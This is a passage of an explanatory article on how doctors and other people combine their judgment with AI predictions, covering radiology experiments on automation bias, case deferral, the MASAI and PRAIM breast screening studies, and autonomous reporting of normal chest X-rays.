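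For each finding, the radiologists gave a probability and, unless they had ruled it out, said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the pooled opinion of five chest specialists.

The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest. CheXpert was more accurate on these than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' probabilities 18% closer to CheXpert's, but did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which CheXpert never had, reduced their average error by 4%.

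Gains and losses cancel out in the average. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and did harm when the AI was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who had been confident that the finding was absent.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source. They worked with log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, because independent pieces of evidence simply add up on that scale:

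log-odds with the AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × log-odds without the AI

An ideal reader would have b and d both equal to 1, and would count as evidence only what the AI adds to what the reader has already seen. The radiologists' d was 0.88, which is close to ideal, but their b was only 0.26. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of a finding at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's prediction should multiply those odds by 8. An ideal reader would arrive at odds of 2 to 1, or 67%, while a reader with the radiologists' weights would arrive at 34%.

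Giving the AI too little weight cannot explain the harm by itself. A reader who makes only this mistake adjusts their judgment in the right direction, but not far enough, so whenever the AI changes that reader's decision, an ideal reader would have changed it too.

The harm comes from treating the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although it is based on the same X-ray the radiologist has read. Suppose a faint shadow makes a radiologist suspicious, and the AI, which has processed the same shadow, gives a probability of 40%. That is higher than for most patients, so the radiologist takes it as confirmation and becomes more suspicious. An ideal reader would become less suspicious, because the AI gave a probability of only 40% despite the visible shadow.

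The researchers grouped the readings by how this mistake should affect them. In the table, error is the absolute difference between the radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict, coded as 0 or 1. The average error across the whole experiment was 0.22.

| Expected effect of treating the AI as independent evidence | Share of readings | Change in error when radiologists saw the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
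| Moves the radiologist the right way, and not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Moves the radiologist the right way, but possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Moves the radiologist the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The three changes, weighted by their shares of the readings, add up to +0.002, which is practically zero. Smaller losses on most of the readings roughly offset a large benefit on a quarter of them.

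Radiologists lowered their estimates on average when the AI predicted with high confidence that a finding was absent, and those were the cases on which they improved. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that fear of liability makes radiologists willing to raise their estimates when the AI flags a possible finding but afraid to lower them.

Two newer papers use the same data. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also reports that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, scored yes-or-no answers across 15 findings and found that accuracy rose slightly with the AI, from 90.1% to 90.6%, or about one more correct answer in every 190. Part of the difference from the original result probably comes from the scoring, since Martin includes many more findings and ignores how far a probability is from 50%.

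Martin also examined which radiologists benefit from AI. An earlier analysis, *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, found that radiologists' unaided performance did not consistently predict how much they benefited. Martin considered accuracy and confidence together, and found larger gains among radiologists who were less accurate without AI and among those whose average confidence was close to their accuracy.

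These patterns are weak. Radiologists who differed by one standard deviation in either trait differed in gain by an average of only 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points, while the gain on individual patients had a standard deviation of more than nine points. The link to calibration was no longer statistically significant under a finer measure, which compares confidence and accuracy at each level of confidence. These results would be of little use to a hospital deciding which radiologists should see the AI's advice.

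### Why the researchers favoured the AI or the radiologist alone

Agarwal and colleagues then used the readings to calculate whether each case, given its AI score, should go to the AI, a radiologist alone or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. They priced a reading at $10 with or without the AI, because its predictions saved no time (they slowed radiologists by about 4%). They tried a wide range of dollar values for the harm of a missed finding. They estimated from the radiologists' follow-up decisions that a false alarm was half as bad as a miss.

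For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. As that cost rises, the share of cases that go to people grows, then levels off at 51%. Most of those cases go to a radiologist who does not see the AI's prediction.

Showing radiologists the AI's prediction is the best arrangement for only a few cases. When the AI is confident, it does better alone than a radiologist who sees its prediction and only partly follows it, and when it is uncertain, its prediction makes the radiologist perform worse. Compared with having radiologists read everything, the most accurate split of cases had a lower cost from errors and saved $4.90 of the $10 per case.

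Better training could change this conclusion, because if radiologists combined the two sources perfectly, many more cases would go to a radiologist with AI help. A hospital would also save less than calculated, because the calculation treats each finding separately. A radiologist who opens an X-ray to look for opacity also sees the heart, so the AI saves a reading only if it can decide every finding on the image.

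The radiologists read ordinary mixtures of cases, so they never experienced a split in which they received only some of them. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that filtering cases may change what people expect of the ones they receive.

### A live test of the split on factual claims

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) directly tested dividing cases between AI and people in a fact-checking experiment. In 2024, about 3,500 US adults judged whether statements were true. Annotators had written the statements from Wikipedia pages. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. The AI was GPT-4o without web access, and the researchers converted its scores into calibrated probabilities.

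In the first stage, 1,501 participants saw the AI's probability for every statement, and the researchers measured how often people were right at each level. When the probability was 50%, where the AI could do no better than chance, people were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, people were right less often than the AI. The researchers therefore let the AI decide the statements outside this range and tested the rule on about 2,000 new participants. The best range to leave to people was slightly narrower when they did not see the AI's probability.

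| Arrangement | Statements judged correctly |
| --- | --- |
| People alone | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |

As in the calculation for X-rays, dividing the cases between the AI and people worked better than giving people advice on all of them. It scored 1.6 points higher than the AI alone. The researchers also trained a model to combine the AI's probability with the answers of people who had seen that probability. This model reached 75.3%, so the simple split had already achieved nearly all of the available benefit.

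This experiment also provides a rare test of the assumption behind simulations on past data, that people judge deferred cases as accurately as they judged the same cases within the full set. When people judged a mixture of all statements without the AI, they were right on about 64% of those in its doubtful range, compared with 68.9% overall, so statements that were hard for the AI were evidently somewhat harder for people too. When people received only the doubtful statements, they were again right about 64% of the time. A simulation that replayed the unaided answers would therefore have predicted the result of this deferral system well.

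The same replay would not have worked for a system that showed people even a very rough version of the AI's assessment. On statements the AI rated as probably false, people were 61% accurate unaided and 73% accurate when they saw a simplified version of its assessment. Participants judged only eight statements under each arrangement, so the experiment cannot show how people would cope with a whole day of difficult cases.

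The researchers also examined why people did not follow the AI when they should have. Unlike the radiologists, these participants gave the AI's probability nearly the right weight but were overconfident in their own judgment. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their slight distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. In an explanation they did not test, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs may overrate themselves but be more open to advice.

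People also made less effort when the AI's answer was more certain. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave a probability of 100% than when it gave 50%. The researchers estimated that this drop in effort only slightly reduced the accuracy of people's own judgments before they took the AI's probability into account. The loss was concentrated on statements that the AI rated as very likely false.

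Because GPT-4o is now an old model, the researchers recalculated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, which was right on 86.4% of the statements by itself. If people respond to its probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's, letting them make every decision with its help would lower accuracy to 83.0%. The best split would give people 13.9% of the statements, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o, and would improve on the AI alone by less than half a percentage point. The 86.4% probably understates the newer model's ability, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors that the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the test set.

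### When people follow wrong advice

People who give an AI's advice too little weight on average can still accept some of its wrong suggestions. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on this problem. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms and saw a suggested BI-RADS category for each one. BI-RADS is the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated them. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

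| Experience of the readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience gave readers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. However, *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* reports that readers of all experience levels were equally likely to follow a suggestion that wrongly made a finding seem less suspicious.

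If these rates applied across the 40 mammograms, inexperienced readers would have rated about 62% correctly and very experienced ones about 71%. A reader who accepted every suggestion would have rated 70% correctly. The inexperienced readers therefore accepted most of the wrong advice and rejected some of the right advice. An AI that is wrong 30% of the time is a severe test, though, and readers who saw so many errors in practice might soon stop trusting it.

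Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran a larger experiment, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, in which 457 US hospital clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure from written cases with X-rays. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from an ordinary model raised accuracy by 2.9 points, or by 4.4 points with explanations, which were highlighted areas on the X-ray. Some clinicians instead saw a deliberately biased model, which might, for example, diagnose pneumonia because a patient was over 80. Its predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with explanations. That 2.2-point difference could be due to chance, so reviewers cannot be expected to notice a bad answer just because the software explains it.

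Comparing people's accuracy on cases the AI gets right with their accuracy on cases it gets wrong can exaggerate automation bias, because the AI tends to fail on difficult cases. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) compared several ways of showing AI output to 69 physicians. The physicians were less accurate on the cases the AI got wrong even when they never saw its answer. Seeing the answer made little difference to their accuracy on those cases, which is evidence against strong automation bias.

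A study can also count ordinary errors as automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* counts an answer as biased if a radiology trainee chooses the same wrong category or treatment plan as the AI, even though some trainees might have made that choice unaided. The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues avoids this problem by including a baseline without AI.

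In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology trainees reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. Some changed their rating because the output showed them something they had missed, and others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. This could be a problem for deferral systems that learn from people's confidence, because that confidence would partly reflect the AI's own output.

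Other results are more favourable to advice. In the prostate MRI study mentioned earlier, AI help raised sensitivity by 2.5 points and specificity by 3.4 compared with unaided readers, according to *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*. This does not contradict the finding by Vaccaro and colleagues that people with AI help often do worse than the AI alone, because that finding uses a different baseline. The same review reports that a more accurate AI improves radiologists' results but also makes them more likely to accept its suggestions. People may therefore find the few errors of a good system the hardest to catch.

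Habits also change over months of use, which short experiments cannot capture. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as their hospital system introduced software to detect blood clots in the lungs. Across more than 100,000 scans, they agreed with 84% of the AI's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. At first they rejected 30% of the positive results, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. Some radiologists still rejected half of them, while others accepted nearly all.

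The researchers found no change in patient mortality. We can't tell from the rate of agreement alone whether the radiologists had learned when to trust the AI or had stopped checking it carefully. We would also need to know how often the results they accepted and rejected were right. Either way, the low weight that radiologists gave to CheXpert in an experiment may not be typical of people who have used an AI every day for two years.

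### What to show with a deferred case

Wrong advice is a particular risk with deferred cases because the AI defers mainly when it is likely to be wrong. Withholding its answer would avoid that risk, but the answer might still contain useful information.

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022) studied an AI that left wildlife photographs to people when its predictions were unreliable. They varied whether participants were told that the AI had deferred and whether they saw its guess. Telling participants about the deferral without showing them the guess made them significantly more accurate. Knowing that the AI had deferred may have led them to look more carefully, while seeing its guess could have drawn them towards a wrong answer.

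In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, showing people the AI's assessment of the deferred statements made almost no difference (74.9% against 74.7%). People saw a probability between 33% and 69%, from which they could learn little except that the AI was unsure. They couldn't see that uncertainty from a guess alone, which may explain why the two experiments' results differ. However, neither experiment compared showing a guess with showing a probability.

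The fact-checking experiment also did not test the effect of a deferral notice. In the version without individual assessments, participants saw the same figure for every deferred statement, 57%, which was the average share of true statements in that group. Showing people this average is a possible compromise, because they learn how common true cases are in their queue without it influencing their judgment of any one case.

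In screening, filtering may change the share of exams with cancer. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that radiologists who receive a list with more cancers than usual may subconsciously change how readily they flag an exam. Telling them the list's actual cancer rate might help them adjust deliberately, although they could also adjust too much.

Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, describe a "guided deferral" system that shares the AI's guess instead of withholding it. An LLM reads medical reports to identify disorders and, when it is uncertain, passes the report to a person with guidance. They report that a pilot study showed the system to be effective in practice. They also point out that standard calibration measures can be misleading when a disorder is rare, and propose a version for such data.

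To learn whether the guidance itself helps, researchers would have to give other people the same deferred reports without the guidance. Sun and colleagues tried a similar comparison for X-rays, but they used stored readings, so nobody read an X-ray knowing that the AI had deferred it.

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested g-AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text about their symptoms but does not give them individual medical advice. It sends a supervising physician a summary of the interview with a proposed diagnosis and treatment plan. The physician can edit the proposal and decides what to tell the patient. Because a physician makes every such decision, g-AMIE has no rule for selecting uncertain cases to hand over.

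The researchers compared g-AMIE with nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and with primary care physicians, all of whom conducted interviews under the same ban on individual advice. Across 60 simulated consultations, g-AMIE took better histories and proposed better diagnoses and plans, and the final decisions after the supervising physicians' review were also better. Supervision took less time than full consultations by physicians had taken in earlier work. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison probably underestimates the clinicians, who were not used to working under the ban.

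This result supports showing a physician a complete proposal, but only in comparison with proposals from other clinicians. The supervisors always saw a proposed diagnosis, so the experiment did not test whether they would have decided better from the interview alone. A physician who reviews a persuasive plan may also miss its errors, as readers missed errors in the mammogram suggestions.

There appears to be no equivalent experiment with professional content moderators. Google's test of AI assistance for human raters and the fact-checking experiment are related, but moderators do a different job. They spend hours at a time applying a platform's written rules, often to insults or threats whose meaning depends on context. The statements in the fact-checking experiment were also politically neutral, and Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky note that people with strong beliefs about a statement may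 respond to an AI differently.

A platform could run the missing experiment fairly easily by hiding the AI's verdict from moderators on a random half of deferred posts. Experienced reviewers would then judge a sample from both halves without knowing what the AI or the first moderator had decided.

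## Trials and programme data from breast screening and chest X-rays

The largest live studies of AI sharing work with doctors come from breast screening. In most of them a radiologist still read every mammogram, so these studies tested AI as triage or advice. There is much less evidence about images that no person reads, and some of it comes from chest X-rays.

### How the Swedish MASAI trial divided the reading

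Researchers led from Lund University ran the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) within Sweden's national screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading, and they excluded 19 from the analysis.

In the AI group of the trial reported by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, commercial software called Transpara scored each exam from 1 to 10, and only exams with a score of 10 had two readers. The radiologists knew the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, they first read the images without marks, then looked again with the AI's marks on suspicious areas. The researchers told them to recall every woman whose exam was among the riskiest 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false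 alarm.

The trial therefore tested several changes at once and cannot show how much each contributed. The researchers showed radiologists the scores partly to influence them. They expected a low score to make radiologists less likely to recall a healthy woman, and a high score to make them less likely to miss a cancer. Researchers who run experiments on automation bias treat this kind of influence as a danger, but in MASAI the rate of false alarms was the same in both groups. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could still come to rely too much on the AI.

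A safety analysis of the first 80,000 women included 39,996 in the AI group. It shows how sharply the scores separated the exams.

| Risk score | Exams | Radiologists per exam | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 exams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 72.3 |

The AI failed to score another 306 exams. The 490 exams with the highest scores, just over 1% of the total, contained 136 of the 244 cancers. Among the exams with scores of 1 to 7, radiologists had to read about 5,000 to find one cancer.

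Two later papers give results for all the women. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports detection and workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) adds the cancers diagnosed later.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
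| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers (a 29% increase) with 48,444 fewer readings (a 44% reduction). It led to 83 more recalls, only slightly more than the number of extra cancers, so it raised hardly any additional false alarms. The researchers did not measure the time saved, but at the 50 exams an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, it would be about 970 hours.

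### Whether the fall in interval cancers could be chance

The main risk of the new arrangement was that a single reader would miss cancers that a second reader would have caught. Some of these would be found later as interval cancers, which tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20% to 30% of interval cancers had looked highly suspicious on the previous mammogram.

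The main test was therefore for non-inferiority. The researchers set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, taking into account how much reading the method would save.

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit is just below 1.20, so AI-supported screening passed the test. At that upper limit, it would lead to about three more interval cancers per 10,000 women.

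The confidence interval also includes 1 (no difference), so the 12% reduction could easily be due to chance. If the two methods were equally good, about four in ten trials of this size would show a difference at least as large. The data are compatible with anything from about a third fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* correctly describes the trial's 12% reduction as statistically nonsignificant, but commentators have often overlooked this. For example, breast radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez calls the reduction a clinically relevant improvement in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026).

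Gommers and colleagues report fewer invasive interval cancers in the AI group than in the control group (75 against 89), fewer that were large or had spread into nearby tissue (38 against 48), and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). They present these figures as descriptive, and even the largest difference, 16 cancers, could be due to chance.

### What the additional cancers mean

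The statistically significant rise in sensitivity is weaker evidence of benefit than it seems. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, or 338 out of 420 in the AI group. Every additional cancer found at screening raises it, even if the number of interval cancers does not fall. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%, so about two thirds of the improvement comes from the additional detections.

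Random assignment should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, but by the end of follow-up, doctors had diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Some of the difference could be chance. The rest must be cancers that standard screening had not yet found, or ones that would never have caused trouble. Diagnosing a cancer that would never have caused trouble is called overdiagnosis, and it exposes women to treatment they do not need.

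Of the 76 additional cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread beyond where they began. The European panel takes the large share of small invasive cancers as a sign of benefit, although small, early cancers are also the most likely to be harmless. Better evidence against overdiagnosis is that AI-supported screening found 12 more high-grade in situ cancers and no more of the lowest grade, which is the least likely to progress.

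The next screening rounds should help to show whether the AI finds cancers earlier. If it does, fewer should remain for radiologists to find in those rounds. Lång and colleagues also suggest that a more sensitive method may raise detection only in the first round, after which detection levels out.

The results come from one country, one type of mammography machine and one AI product. Sixteen radiologists at one unit did all the reading, and 14 of them had more than five years of experience in breast imaging. Only those with more than two years of experience could read alone. A programme with less experienced staff might lose more by dropping the second reading. Even so, many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

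### PRAIM, where radiologists chose when to use the AI

The German PRAIM study covered more women than MASAI but did not assign them at random. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed the exams of 461,818 women screened between July 2021 and February 2023. The 12 sites used software from Vara, whose staff were part of the research team.

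The software labelled the least suspicious exams, 56.7% of the total, as "normal", and radiologists could see the label in their worklist before they opened an exam. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it provided a "safety net". The radiologist first read the exam without help. If they judged it unsuspicious, the software showed an alert with the suspicious area marked, which they could accept or reject.

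The late alert limits automation bias because radiologists must form their own judgment first. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the label could instead exploit automation bias to prevent false alarms, since radiologists may be less inclined to recall a woman whose exam is labelled normal by the AI. People still made the decision in both cases, but the alert is a form of advice, while the label mainly affects how much attention an exam gets. The median reading time was 16 seconds for exams with the label and 30 seconds for those with neither label nor alert.

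Letting radiologists choose when to use Vara's viewer caused a serious problem for the comparison. Some used it for all the exams labelled normal and then switched to their usual software for the rest. The usual software had better tools for examining suspicious images and made it easier to discuss cases with colleagues who had used the same program. Since an exam counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers had used the viewer, the AI group ended up with too many easy exams. The researchers learned of this habit during data collection and had to change their analysis plan.

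They corrected for it with a method called overlap weighting. For each exam, they estimated how likely its readers were to use the AI, given who the readers were and whether the exam had the label. Exams counted most when their readers were about equally likely to use the AI or not, and least when the readers were almost certain to use it or almost certain not to.

| | AI, raw | Control, raw | AI, weighted | Control, weighted |
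| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

The usually cited results are weighted, and show 17.6% more cancers found with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and about the same number of recalls. In the raw figures, the AI group had only 8% more cancers found and 16% more recalls. The finding that AI did not increase recalls therefore depends entirely on the weighting. The difference between the raw and weighted figures suggests that the teams who used the AI most also recalled the most women.

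Weighting can correct only for what the researchers recorded. If radiologists also switched software because an image looked difficult, some bias remains. Eisemann and colleagues ran a check where no difference should have appeared and found one of 0.8%, but with an uncertainty of about 11 percentage points either way, so the check could have missed a moderate bias.

The safety net provides evidence that does not depend on comparing the two groups. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about 0.8 per 1,000 women, most of the estimated gain of 1.0 per 1,000. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the other reader might have caught some of them. It is not yet known how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were also correct.

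Overdiagnosis is a greater concern here than in MASAI. Detection of in situ cancers of the milk ducts rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, which accounted for more than half of the total gain. Detection of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, which could be due to chance. The study does not yet include interval cancers, which take two to three years of follow-up to count.

### Results from other screening programmes

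Denmark's programme shows a similar pattern. According to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, the detection rate rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 exams with AI-assisted reading. False alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and radiologists had 33.5% less reading to do. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes over the same period may explain part of the difference.

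In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study cited by Eisemann and colleagues, AI replaced one of the two readers. One reader with AI found 4% more cancers than double reading and led to 4% fewer recalls. Imperial College London describes a British study that tested the same idea on 115,973 past exams from five screening services. The AI found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, while the first human reader found 7.54. Using the AI as the second reader would have cut the number of readings by 32%. The British figures have the usual limits of a simulation because the study used past exams.

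Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, pooled studies published up to the end of 2025. In five non-randomised studies, including PRAIM, screening with AI found 22% more cancers (confidence interval 8% to 37%). In three randomised or paired trials, it found 13% more, but the interval ranged from 17% fewer to 55% more. Ciurescu and colleagues note that bias in the non-randomised studies would produce this pattern, so they give most weight to the randomised evidence.

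The review concludes that the evidence supports using AI as a second reader and for triage, but not as a replacement for the radiologist. When the AI judged every exam alone, its average sensitivity was 73.3% and its specificity 92.4%. Its accuracy varied so much between studies that the review advises each programme to test a product on its own exams before using it. These figures matter less for deferral, where the AI decides only the exams it scores as least suspicious. The review also ends too early to include AITIC and the final MASAI result.

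### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

Several studies provide data for estimating how many more cancers screening would miss if the AI closed the lowest-risk exams by itself. This is the number of cancers that radiologists found among those exams. It excludes interval cancers, because the radiologists missed those too.

| Data | Exams the AI would close | Cancers that radiologists found among them |
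| --- | --- | --- |
| Norway, scores 1–5 | 55.4% | 15 of 688 (2.2%) |
| Norway, scores 1–7 | 70.8% | 21 of 688 (3.1%) |
| MASAI safety analysis, scores 1–7 | 76.2% | 6 of 244 (2.5%) |
| PRAIM, readers with AI, "normal" exams | 59.4% | 20 of 1,679 (1.2%) |
| PRAIM, readers without AI, "normal" exams | 53.3% | 25 of 1,202 (2.1%) |

The Norwegian figures come from *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, a simulation on 99,489 past exams. Across the five rows, closing more than half of the exams would have missed one to three of every 100 cancers that were found.

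In PRAIM, radiologists found 0.23 cancers per 1,000 exams that the AI considered normal when they read without the AI, and 0.13 when at least one of them used the viewer that displayed the label. The numbers are small and the groups were not randomised, but the label may have made radiologists less careful. If so, the cancers found with the label visible understate how many a programme would miss by closing those exams. At the higher rate, radiologists would have found about 36 such cancers in the AI group instead of 20, still only about 2% of all cancers found in that group.

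Gains on the other exams can outweigh such losses. Eisemann and colleagues recalculated their results as if nobody had read the exams labelled normal. Detection was still 16.7% higher and recalls were 15% lower than in the control group. Radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer exams to read. This calculation has all the weaknesses of the original comparison.

The Spanish trial AITIC tested such an arrangement on new exams from 31,301 women. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the AI-supported strategy found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 for double reading, and reduced the reading workload by 63.6%. It also raised the recall rate from 4.8% to 5.5%. For this group, that means about 30 more cancers detected and 220 more recalls. The share of recalled women who had cancer therefore stayed about the same, whereas it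 rose in MASAI.

The gain in AITIC depended on the type of image. With ordinary digital mammography, the AI-supported strategy found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women, and the recall rate rose by 1.3 percentage points. With tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image of the breast, the detection and recall rates changed little, but the workload still fell by 65.5%.

ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* shows that all exams in AITIC also had standard double reading, so the AI's decisions to close exams were only hypothetical. None of these studies counted interval cancers among women whose mammograms no radiologist read.

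Symptoms are another reason for caution, because an AI that receives only the images cannot take them into account. In the MASAI safety analysis, 114 of the 440 recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9 were due to symptoms the women had reported themselves, such as a lump. A programme would therefore need to send women with symptoms to a radiologist whatever their score.

Newer software may miss fewer cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a commercial AI on the same Norwegian exams. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45%. The update therefore brought the AI closer to the radiologists' judgments but did not help it detect more of the cancers they had missed.

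### Normal chest X-rays

Chest X-rays make up about 40% of diagnostic imaging, and about 330,000 X-rays in the United Kingdom have been waiting more than 30 days for a report (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026, *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*). AI could clear part of this backlog if it reported the normal X-rays on its own. The task is less well defined than in breast screening, because a chest X-ray can show many different diseases and doctors have no agreed definition of "normal". A finding that is harmless in an elderly patient with chronic lung disease might need attention in a young one.

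ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, removes X-rays from the radiologist's worklist when it is highly confident that they are normal, according to AuntMinnie's *Sectra to acquire AI radiology developer Oxipit*. It was the first AI with European certification for this use. Oxipit says in its *Knowledge hub* that a public clinic in Lithuania, which takes more than 2,700 chest X-rays a month, lets the software report up to 80% of the routine healthy ones. Oxipit does not state how many X-rays that is or how many findings the software has missed.

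Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* describes a test of ChestLink on past X-rays from 1,529 patients. ChestLink flagged 1,090 of 1,100 abnormal X-rays, or 99.1%, while radiologists' original reports mentioned an abnormality in only 72.3%. The difference was smaller for critical findings (99.8% against 93.5%). Radiologists may have deliberately left out some minor findings that did not matter for the patient, so they did not necessarily overlook the other 27.7%.

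An AI can easily reach a sensitivity near 100% by calling most X-rays abnormal. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which settings with a sensitivity above 99% had a specificity of only 28% to 67%. At 28%, radiologists would still have to read almost three quarters of the normal X-rays. The false alarms might also affect their judgment and lead to unnecessary tests.

The largest of these tests is Storey, Chung and colleagues' *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (2026). It was a silent trial, meaning the AI processed new cases without influencing anyone's care. Over 12 months, a commercial AI from Annalise assessed 63,083 chest X-rays at five British hospital sites and classified 12,422 (20%) as normal. The researchers compared these results with the radiologists' reports, and experts reviewed the disagreements and found 31 clinically significant misses, mostly subtle or overlapping abnormalities.

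Storey and colleagues give the miss rate as 0.05% of all X-rays. For a system that closes normal cases without a radiologist, the miss rate among closed cases is more relevant. That rate is five times as high, at 31 out of 12,422, or one in 400. The true rate may be higher still, because experts reviewed only the cases where the AI and the radiologist disagreed, so abnormalities that both missed were not counted. Storey and colleagues propose giving lower priority to the X-rays that the AI classifies as normal, which would be triage.

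The severity of the misses matters as well as their number. HCPLive reports that in a 2024 Danish study by Plesner and colleagues, the AI's critical miss rate was 2.2%, compared with 1.1% for radiologists. Plesner suggests that radiologists make less harmful mistakes because they take the patient's situation into account. In a press release from RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, Plesner nevertheless estimates that AI could report more than 20% of all chest X-rays with fewer clinically relevant errors than radiologists currently make. The miss rate and this estimate probably refer to different thresholds, as a stricter threshold means fewer misses but fewer X-rays reported by AI. Plesner recommends testing a suggested threshold in live use before wide adoption.

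Once no radiologist reads the X-rays that the AI classifies as normal, a hospital loses its usual way of noticing mistakes. Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists report a random selection of these X-rays, but such checks would be slow to detect a problem. If radiologists at the five British sites read 5% of them, they would read about 620 a year and find one or two significant misses. If the AI's miss rate doubled, they would find about three, an increase that is hard to distinguish from chance. For mammograms with the lowest scores in MASAI, radiologists would have to read about 5,000 to find one cancer.

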